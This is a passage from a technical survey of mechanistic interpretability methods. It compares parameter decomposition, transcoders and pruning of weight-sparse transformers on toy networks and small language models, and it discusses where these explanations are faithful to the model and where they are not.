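They then made the task harder by inserting a matrix between the two halves of the network that passes on the hidden values unchanged. This tests for a weakness of autoencoders and transcoders, which tend to split one feature into ever finer ones as the dictionary grows. The right answer is five subcomponents for the arrows and two for the inserted matrix, since a rank-two matrix takes two rank-one subcomponents to build. The stochastic method returned these seven, while the attribution-based method failed. The directions of the inserted matrix's two subcomponents are arbitrary,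 as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out for such cases, so the test can check only their number and their sum.

### More functions than neurons

The next toy network has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time and the rest between −1 and 1. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of only 50 neurons reads from this space and adds its results to it, and the transpose of the matrix then produces the outputs. One neuron can compute ReLU for one input, so a simple solution would handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the others. The trained network did better, apparently by using several neurons for each function and sharing them between functions. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation, and they expected one component for each of the 100 functions.

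The attribution-based method started with 130 components, because some always fall out of use during training, and it found one for each function. As a check, the researchers removed half of the components at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, and the error rose sharply when they didn't. But some components also did part of the work for a second input, and removing one of these damaged the output whenever that second input was active.

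Like the older method, the stochastic method found 100 parts in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one per input. The results differed for the matrix that carries the neurons' results back. The older method split this matrix by input too, while the newer one found 50 subcomponents. Many of these were in use whichever input was on, so together they amounted to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the newer result is right and attribute the older one to a badly chosen k, the number of components the user allows to be active. Their evidence is that the newer parts match each neuron's contribution more closely and don't take on second functions.

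Geometry also supports the newer answer. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so a part that reads one input hardly responds to the others. But 50 neurons can't hold 100 perpendicular patterns. If the second matrix had a separate part for each input, these parts would respond to each other's signals, and removing the supposedly idle ones would change the output.

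Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure which of the two answers was correct, and that the decomposition clearly pointed to the second. The second answer may well be right, but for this matrix they had no known answer to test the method against.

The splitting of subcomponents that was later traced to a mathematical error also appeared in this network. When the penalty on importance was too weak, several subcomponents of the first matrix were important for the same input. A moderate penalty gave 100 subcomponents in the first matrix and 50 in the second. A strong penalty split the second matrix into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per input, which resembles the older method's result. The problem could be detected without knowing the correct answer, because importances that should have been 1 were far lower and the subcomponents reproduced the output badly.

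The error was in the function that converts the helper network's output into an importance between 0 and 1. Such a function is flat outside that range, which stops the helper from learning there, so Bushnaq and colleagues gave it a slight slope. The *SPD paper report*, a log of the experiments, explains that the importances in the penalty must not go negative, because training would then not push them to be sparse. The problem came from another version of the function, which let importances fall slightly below zero. Without the expected count of 50, it would have been easy to mistake the extra pieces for finer structure in the network.

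To test mechanisms spread over several layers, Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers. The attribution-based method again found components that each covered one function, now with neurons in both layers, but more of them than before covered two functions. The stochastic method handled this network and one with three layers, 51 neurons and 102 inputs, but its results on these deeper networks depended on the random starting point. In the two-layer network, its parts also gave the neurons slightly too much influence, for reasons that Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand.

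These tests were not entirely blind, because Bushnaq and colleagues already knew which groups of subcomponents to expect and so grouped them into mechanisms by hand.

### A wrong answer key

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat and colleagues later found that the compressed-computation network doesn't work the way its designers thought. The network has a direct path from input to output that bypasses the neurons. This path should return each x unchanged, but it also mixes in a little of every other input because the 100 random directions aren't exactly perpendicular. The neurons can therefore reduce the error by cancelling this leakage, which is a separate task from computing ReLU. The network's advantage over the simple solution grew with the leakage and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed it.

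The 100 parts that both methods found in the first matrix are still a correct division of the weights. The account of what those weights achieve was wrong, and the close match between the recovered and expected parts did not reveal the error. One reason is that in each of these networks, every input has its own direction and switches on independently of the others, so dividing the first matrix by input is natural whatever the neurons then compute.

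The same kind of network can learn to share its neurons properly if one removes the direct path and trains on the fourth power of the error, which heavily penalizes ignoring half of the inputs. Each input then gets a code of five to seven neurons. A description with three adjustable numbers captures most of this solution, but its error is 13 percent higher than the network's, even when it is given the trained network's own codes.

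### A classifier with a hidden target

Pearce and colleagues tested bilinear layers on a puzzle that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Casper trained a network to label images of handwritten digits by a secret rule, and challenged others to find the rule. It labelled an image "true" if the image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle, but they had to combine methods and use the dataset and a hint.

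The eigenvector method doesn't work on Casper's architecture, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule. For the output direction "true minus false", one positive eigenvalue was large and the others were close to zero. Its eigenvector, viewed as an image, was a template for the hidden 1. One template is enough for both halves of the rule because the layer squares the match between the image and the template. The match is large and positive for an image like the target and large and negative for its negative, so both squares are large. If an image contains some of each, the two parts partly cancel.

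Recovering this rule from the weights alone is impressive, but few rules would suit the method so well, because the square of one linear function computes almost exactly "similar or opposite". Also, the puzzle's function is known, but its mechanism is not. Finding the template shows what the layer computes from its inputs, but the hidden units might compute it in any of several ways, as with networks A and B.

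The analysis also revealed two smaller eigenvectors that seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images. One of them appeared to penalise diagonal shapes. Both disappeared when Pearce and colleagues increased the regularisation, which discourages overfitting during training. If we scored the method against Casper's rule alone, these eigenvectors would count as mistakes. But the network does compute them, so an accurate account has to include them.

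### Right outputs from the wrong steps

Tests on networks whose mechanism is known are especially good at exposing an explanation that reproduces the outputs but describes the wrong computation. Two toy models expose this failure in transcoders. In one, the transcoder describes a mechanism the model doesn't use, and in the other it leaves out a step.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, uses a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these two features for every coordinate. When one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), was repeated in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects p and outputs p, although the layer treats p like any other input. Repeating p in only about 5 percent of the data was enough.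 This happens because training rewards sparsity, and the memorised feature handles p with one active feature, while describing the layer's actual mechanism takes three.

Suppose the new feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and the ordinary features are inactive near p. On p, the transcoder gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If we lower x₁ to 0.9, the real layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because x₁ now affects all three outputs instead of only the first.

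To remove the memorised feature, Olah added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes with each input. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the ordinary features came out slightly rotated. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be good in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that an explanation should ignore.

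Olah also points out that an ordinary transcoder can't differ much from the network's own computation, because it has to reproduce the result of each layer in turn. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps, because its features read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a hand-written network that takes four inputs, a to d, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d.

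The first layer has two pairs of neurons. One pair computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), and the other does the same for c and d. In each pair, exactly one neuron outputs 1 if the two inputs differ, and both output 0 if they match. The second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output, and the other four activated when a pair matched. Because the transcoder is right on every possible input, comparing outputs can't reveal that it skips the network's second step. Ablation can, because removing the second-layer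 neuron from the real network removes the answer. A transcoder trained layer by layer did find the second step.

The sparsity penalty also encourages this error, because it rises very little when an active feature writes to more layers. In a common form of the penalty, a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features incur four times as much. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes yield very different circuits for the same behaviour. However, nobody knows the right answer in those models, and the layer-by-layer account could be the wrong one.

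Both errors depend on replacing the network's weights with new ones. Parameter decomposition is less prone to them, because the second-layer neuron's weights must appear somewhere in the sum, and the network cannot produce a positive answer without those weights.

### Sixty-four circuits in eight parts

Parameter decomposition has its own blind spot, which is easy to see in a hand-built network. *Ping pong computation in superposition* shows a way for many small circuits to share one wider network without error, as long as exactly one runs on each input. The construction divides each layer into blocks of memory, much as some programs alternate between two buffers.

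Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 circuits in layers of width 21. Each circuit contributes a rank-one piece to a weight matrix, and the circuits fall into groups of eight that start from, or lead to, exactly the same neurons. The pieces in each group therefore share a direction and add up to a rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents can represent all 64 circuits exactly.

The merged version meets every condition of the stochastic method. Its parts sum to the weights, and each part matters only when one of its eight circuits is running, so any combination of idle parts can be removed. The importance penalty is the same for eight merged parts as for 64 separate ones. Only the frequency penalty of the later, adversarial method favours the separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues use this theoretical example to illustrate why they added the frequency penalty.

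Although eight parts describe the same weights as 64, there is a reason to prefer 64 that doesn't depend on what the designer intended. Someone who used the eight merged parts to delete one circuit would delete seven others along with it.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

The mechanisms of these networks are not all known with equal certainty. In the Boolean network, anyone can confirm the second step by removing a neuron. In the compressed-computation network, the expected mechanism was an educated guess about what training would produce. Even for the network with five arrows, Braun and colleagues call the columns of the weight matrix only "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms.

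Guesses about which mechanism a trained network will learn are often partly wrong. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies networks that receive many yes-or-no inputs, few of them on at once, and must compute the AND of every pair, which means 190 outputs for 20 inputs. Theorists had designed a sparse circuit for this task, but *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that training found a dense one, in which every neuron helps to compute every output. *Computation in superposition* first builds a network by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, then examines a trained network, which used the hand-built mechanism only in part. In both cases, using the design as the answer key for a trained network would have penalised an accurate method.

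Writing or compiling the weights avoids this problem, but then the mechanism has the form that its designer found natural. A method that fails on such a network has a fault that needs explaining. A success shows that the method can recover mechanisms of that form, but a network trained on ordinary text may contain other forms. The trained network's features may also overlap and occur together, and nobody knows in advance how many there are. Researchers can close some of the gap between the two kinds of network in steps. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues mention that parameter decomposition has recovered induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next.

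A method can do well on toy networks and still have an important weakness. The stochastic method recovered the expected parts in every toy model in its paper, but its vulnerability to deliberately chosen masks became clear only when Bushnaq and colleagues moved on to language models.

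## Removing parts of transformers trained with few weights

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a language model trained on ordinary text against which to check a proposed circuit. They therefore test the circuit by removing either it or everything outside it, then measuring how well the model still does a task. The results should be easiest to interpret in a model that has few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

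### One weight in a thousand

The models are small transformers that learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the training procedure set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. It also limited nonzero activations to about one in four. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

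One of the researchers explains in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training a model with few nonzero weights is a simple way to be sure that the interactions are sparse and that there are no interference weights, the small connections that superposition creates between unrelated features. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

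They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all layers share. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. To find the circuit, they trained a mask that kept or removed each node, minimising a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes kept. The mask was the same for every text and position. They froze each removed node at its average value over the training text.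 They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Making the models larger without adding nonzero weights improved their predictions and made the circuits smaller.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

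The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer has a positive activation on both single and double opening quotation marks, so it detects the start of a string. A second neuron's activation is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so its sign indicates the type of mark.

An attention head in layer 10 then carries the type forward. Such a head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies the value mostly from the positions that match best. Here the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is about the same at every position. If ten ordinary words each get a raw strength of 0 and the opening mark gets 5, softmax gives the mark 94 percent of the attention, and the head copies nearly all of the mark's value to the end of the string. A positive value there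 raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that one could understand this circuit without choosing a task first. Their other circuits are less isolated. The one for nested lists uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description add another 1,217. They chose the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

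Two ablation tests support the circuits. Freezing every node outside a circuit leaves the model able to do the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Freezing only the few nodes inside it makes performance collapse, so the circuit is also necessary. The second test matters because a set of parts could be capable of the task without the intact model ever relying on it.

Gao and colleagues also checked one of their simplifications in the full model by fixing the query of the quotation-mark head at a constant. This raised the loss over all the training text by 0.000026, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for most of what the query contributes.

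The list circuit needed more simplification. One attention layer measures the nesting depth and the next amplifies the result. The researchers removed the amplifying layer and scaled up the earlier signal by hand. They had evidence that this was harmless, because replacing the amplified signal with a multiple of the earlier one did much less damage than deleting it. But they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. The simplified circuit also leaves out a step that the model performs.

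Passing tests of sufficiency and necessity doesn't establish what a node does, because a node can pass both while doing one thing in the full model and another once its neighbours are frozen. Causal scrubbing, a stricter procedure from 2022, requires that an irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, and that two values can be swapped if the explanation treats them as equivalent. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard, and that in early experiments the requirement on irrelevant nodes alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

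### Circuits that are small, readable and wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The models had two layers and were trained on simple stories, with between one weight in 64 and one in 500 nonzero. Their three tasks were to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

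The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. One contained a node that was positive if the first name was female and negative if it was male, and that lowered the score of "him".

Drori then tested a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No text would have taught the model this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but a circuit of 30 nodes would normally count as a success.

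This result is less surprising given the size of the search. Even with only 1,000 candidate nodes, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30, and the optimiser searches for one that gives the required answers. The model already contained the information about gender, so pruning only had to connect it to the wrong words. A made-up task like this is a useful control, because a small circuit is weak evidence of a mechanism if a made-up task needs one nearly as small.

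Circuits for real tasks were also inaccurate descriptions of the model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns kept this head but none of its queries or keys, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. Someone reading this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use attention to pick out the name.

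Other nodes changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model, but after pruning it was negative on female names. This could happen if, for example, the node had been 1 on male names and 0 on female names, and pruning removed another node that added 1 on every name. The values would become 0 and −1. The difference between them would be unchanged, so later nodes could still use it, but a label based on the pruned activations would be wrong for the original model. Some changes were larger than a shift. A node that separated questions from statements in the pruned model did not do so at the end of sentences in the full model, so it can't have been helping the full model choose a question mark.

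Drori's last experiment tested the circuits on new inputs. The training prompts for the "him" or "her" task always contained one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the correct rule gives "him" and the other gives "her". The full model was right on 89 percent of the mixed prompts and 81 percent of the same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule.

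Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they followed only the wrong rule. Other runs produced circuits that generalised. The model's weights were the same in every run, so a circuit's success on the training prompts did not determine which rule it followed.

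### How layer normalisation can help

Layer normalisation, which divides activations by a measure of their overall size, may be part of the explanation. Suppose the activations just before the final normalisation have two coordinates. The first favours the correct word, and the second holds everything else. In the full model, ten nodes each add 1 to the first coordinate, and other activity puts 20 in the second. The result, (10, 20), has a length of 22.4, so dividing by the length gives the correct word a support of 0.45.

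Suppose pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and sets everything else to zero. The activations are then (1, 0), with length 1, so the support after division is 1. This one node now gives the correct word more than twice the support that all ten gave it in the full model. If we instead divided by the original 22.4, its support would be only 0.04. Pruning can thus make a small contributor look sufficient by removing the other activity that made the divisor large.

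Drori confirmed that activations before the final normalisation were smaller in the pruned models. Fixing every divisor at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger at the same loss. This correction is sensible but didn't solve the problem, because it improved generalisation to same-gender prompts for circuits from a model 3,072 units wide but worsened it for circuits from one 1,024 units wide. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice may have affected a whole set of runs.

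### Zero or the average

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average value. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, although a commenter on the post said they generally found the opposite. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

The two kinds of ablation test different things. If a node has the value 3 on every text, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on, so the node looks important. Freezing it at its average changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. To learn how a model does tasks like distinguishing "he" from "she", it is usually better to freeze nodes at their averages, because a node whose value never changes can't carry the distinction.

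Mean ablation, which replaces a node's activation with its average, can set the node to a value it never takes. For example, a node that is 1 half the time and −1 the other half has an average of 0. In a sparse model, many activations are already zero, so setting a node to zero may be less disruptive than in other models. The post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a case from a different model in which one attention head appeared to drive a feature under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. It attributes the disagreement to the heads never having output exactly zero during training.

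*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) had already identified six ways in which ablation experiments vary, and found that the scores of three published circuits depended heavily on these details. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposed a third option, freezing a part at the constant that harms the model least. This produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. Given Drori's experiments, however, small size and low loss are not enough to recommend an ablation method.

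Gao and colleagues defend using the average as a conservative choice. They accept that it can put the network in a state it would never otherwise reach, but they expect this to hurt performance much more often than it helps, which would make circuits look too large rather than too small. That is plausible for removals chosen at random, but the pruning procedure searches for removals that lower the loss, so it can find the cases where the unusual state helps.

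They have a better argument against activation patching, which replaces a node's value with its value on a paired example. In their task about variables, the two examples in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping values between them leaves the name intact, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to where the model uses it. Mean ablation finds that part because it removes the name.

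### Is sparse training at fault?

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A better test would start with a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to satisfy it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One candidate measure was whether a circuit contains the nodes that do the most damage when removed one at a time. All the circuits did badly on it, but Drori doubts it is the right measure, because many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only have kept the activations in their normal range.

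A researcher who works on parameter decomposition commented that his group had seen similar failures, and attributed them to removing important nodes whose effects cancel. To fix this, he proposed removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, as Bushnaq and colleagues do for their decompositions. The nonsense circuit would probably fail such a test, since it depends on a particular set of nodes being absent.

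Commenters also discussed earlier findings that masks can make networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. One reader compared this to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one finds a usable screw, which wouldn't prove that the shape of a real screw reveals nothing about its purpose. This is a fair point, but success on the task isn't enough to tell a real screw from a lucky find.

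OpenAI does not appear to have published a formal reply. The original paper had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. When *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, its abstract still said the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor".

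Drori did not examine OpenAI's own circuits, and some of the evidence for those circuits doesn't depend on pruning. The researchers used the full model to test both the constant query and an attack based on the bracket-counting circuit. The quotation-mark circuit is therefore better supported than its size and loss alone suggest. The average 16-fold difference in size lacks such support because it comes from automatic pruning on all 20 tasks.

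### From sparse models to ordinary ones

One way to get a sparse model with less compute is to train a dense one and then delete most of its weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes a model's decisions simpler, using vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights and briefly retrained the models to recover accuracy. The control was a dense model given the same retraining.

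For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to that class. The procedure corrected two faults that Drori had pointed out. It trained each circuit to match the model's decisions, including its mistakes, so a circuit was not rewarded for being more accurate than the model. It also prevented layer normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes. Zhang then compared only circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well.

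The pruned models' weights were more modular, dividing more cleanly into groups with few connections between them, but the models' decisions did not become simpler. A circuit contained 15.0 percent of the nodes on average in the dense model and 15.6 to 15.9 percent in the four main pruned models. Retraining without pruning also enlarged the circuits slightly. The pruned circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights throughout, and the circuits took up no smaller a share of the remaining weights.

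Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured circuits mainly by their edges, which gives a model with few edges an advantage even if each decision involves as many nodes as in a dense model. That advantage can't fully explain the OpenAI result, since Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. Zhang suggests that training under a limit on weights lets a model organise its computation around that limit, whereas deleting weights later only thins out a computation that is already organised. Nobody has tested this by training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start.

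Zhang also found that the pruning procedure can affect the result even when removed nodes keep their average values. When trained on labels instead of the model's decisions, circuits could learn to identify images of one class as another, unrelated class, with 92.9 percent accuracy on new images. This resembles Drori's nonsense task. Circuits trained on completely random labels stayed near chance, so pruning could only repurpose distinctions the model already made. Two searches on the same model gave circuits of about the same size that shared only about 65 percent of the nodes found by either.

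But the circuits did contain weights that matter to each class. Zhang deleted 70 percent of the dense model's weights without retraining, then restored some of the deleted weights in one class's circuit. With one method of choosing which weights to delete, this undid 93 percent of the total damage to the classes, measured by the model's probability for the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42 percent. Accuracy on American alligators, for instance, fell from 92 to 48 percent and returned to 92 when Zhang restored weights from their own circuit. This is better evidence than sufficiency alone, because the circuits came from the intact model and correctly predicted where repairs would help, but it doesn't show what the weights compute.

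To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated change therefore influences the dense model, but the sparse model is a separate model trained to imitate the dense one, and the dense model may process the quotation mark in different steps from the sparse one.

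*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works directly on the trained weights, approximating a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. These units are rank-one, like the pieces in parameter decomposition. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, though one version uses no text.

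To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked, and freeze the rest at their averages. They do this for one matrix at a time in GPT-2 and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. At the same levels of sufficiency and necessity, their circuits had fewer edges and units than those from transcoders or a modified version of VPD. They left the original VPD out of this comparison because its replacement of a single matrix did not reproduce the model well enough.

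Ranking units leaves less room for accidental solutions than searching through combinations of them, so these circuits may avoid some of the problems that Drori found. But Yan and colleagues still test for sufficiency and necessity under mean ablation, and they run the tests on the network with AB in place of W. AB only approximates W, and the original network has no units that correspond to the columns of A. A small circuit of these units may conveniently describe what the matrix does for a task without showing how the network divides up the computation.

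## Removing parts of a language model whose weights have been decomposed

The parts in a parameter decomposition add up to the network's weights, so researchers can test an explanation by removing pieces of the original network rather than of a substitute. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind on a complete language model. They applied VPD, the adversarial version of the method, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code.

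The decomposition covered the 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens (words and pieces of words) into activations and back. The method started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, the helper network rated only 205 of these, about 2 percent, as important at a given position in a text. If these ratings are correct, the model can work without the others at that position.

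### What the model loses

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing different amounts of the supposedly unimportant weights and measuring the loss on new text. They also left out the remainder, Δ, in every row except the first.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
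| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column compares each altered model with the original at an earlier stage of its training. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so 12 percent means that the model with only its important parts predicts about as well as the original did after 12,000 steps. Models improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of the training. Leaving out Δ, for example, raises the loss by only 0.01, but this is equivalent to losing the last 18 percent of training. A loss of 2.71 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a 1 in 15 chance, and a loss of 2.94 means 1 in 19.

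Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 and recovered 10 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues altered every layer of their own model and recovered between 8 and 27 percent when they removed parts. The two models are very different, so the comparison is only rough.

Oddly, the model does better with random amounts of the unimportant parts left in than with all of them removed. One possible explanation is that these parts together still help a little, since random removal leaves about half of each one in place on average. Another is that training includes random removal but never removes all the unimportant parts at once. Bushnaq and colleagues left this case out of training because the method could score almost perfectly on it without capturing any more of the model's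 computation.

### What an adversary can find

Bushnaq and colleagues then used an optimiser to search for the removals of unimportant parts that would most damage the model's predictions. They measured the damage as a divergence, which is zero if the altered model makes the same predictions as the original. After 20 steps of optimisation the divergence was 0.83, meaning that tokens to which the original model gave a high probability typically got a bit less than half that probability. The altered model could still write text that was not complete nonsense.

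The divergence then rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, all of it caused by parts that the decomposition labels unimportant. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. After 320 steps, the altered model is much worse than that because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

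The label means that removing a random selection of these parts does moderate damage to the model, not that the parts play no role in the computation. Some of the damage may come from the noise of idle circuits in superposition, although this effect is limited because the optimiser had to use the same removals for all 128 texts in a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive and suspect that better training could make a decomposition substantially more robust. If so, part of the damage comes from faults in this decomposition rather than from the network itself.

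The adversarial penalty helped. A control run with the same settings but no penalty had a much higher loss when most of the unimportant weight was removed.

### Fourteen parts or 158

Robustness matters even more for explaining a single prediction. After the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set of them that still produces this prediction.

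Ordinary pruning, which switches off everything outside the chosen set, left 14 parts. With only these parts, the model predicts the bracket correctly. Their connections suggest that attention in layer 2 (the layers are numbered 0 to 3) carries information about the open bracket to the last position, and MLP parts in layers 2 and 3 turn it into a prediction. But the prediction fails completely under adversarial removal of the other parts. When the search also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial removal, it kept 158 parts.

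Ordinary pruning can miss parts that a model relies on, such as the attention in layer 1. Removing that layer's attention output parts at the last position of the original model lowers the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on them. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same parts from the 158-part set. When they switched off everything outside the set, as in ordinary pruning, the probability stayed at almost 1, which on its own would suggest that layer 1's attention is irrelevant to this prediction. With adversarial removal outside the set, the probability fell to 0.021.

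The larger set also suggests how the layers work together. Layer 1 passes on information about the open bracket, partly because it always attends to recent tokens and partly because it attends to punctuation. This information helps to trigger a query in layer 2 that is specific to opening brackets and similar marks. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed layer 2's attention output parts from the original model, it still predicted a closing bracket of some kind, but the probability of an angle bracket dropped to 0.02 and that of a round one rose from 0.079 to 0.279. Removing two MLP parts, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3, had a similar effect and lowered the probability of the angle bracket to 0.046. These removals are the best evidence in the case study because both were made in the original model.

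The same pattern appeared with the prompt "The princess lost", after which the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning left six parts, which carry the information that a princess is female and that a pronoun is likely after "lost". On their own, these parts raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but under adversarial removal it fell below 0.0005. Pruning with adversarial removal left 150 parts, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same test. Pruning with random removal alone left 14 parts, which did no better than the six under adversarial removal.

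The six parts alone give "her" a higher probability than the full model's 0.586, which is a bad sign. The pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the full model, so it could remove parts that favour other words without penalty. Drori's circuits in weight-sparse models had a related fault, since they also did the task without describing how the full model does it.

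The larger sets may also be incomplete. Their adversary took only four steps and could attack only parts that the helper had already rated important somewhere in the prompt, so a longer search might show that more parts are needed. The difference in size also isn't due to the adversary alone. Bushnaq and colleagues penalised importance twice as strongly when searching for the 14-part set as for the 158-part set, and about 11 times as strongly for the six-part set as for the 150-part set. The stronger penalty may have removed some of the parts missing from the small sets.

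They also haven't explained what all 150 or 158 parts do. They traced the strongest connections and say this is far from a complete account. A robust explanation of even one token in a very small model is too long for a person to take in easily.

### Attention behaviours that span several heads

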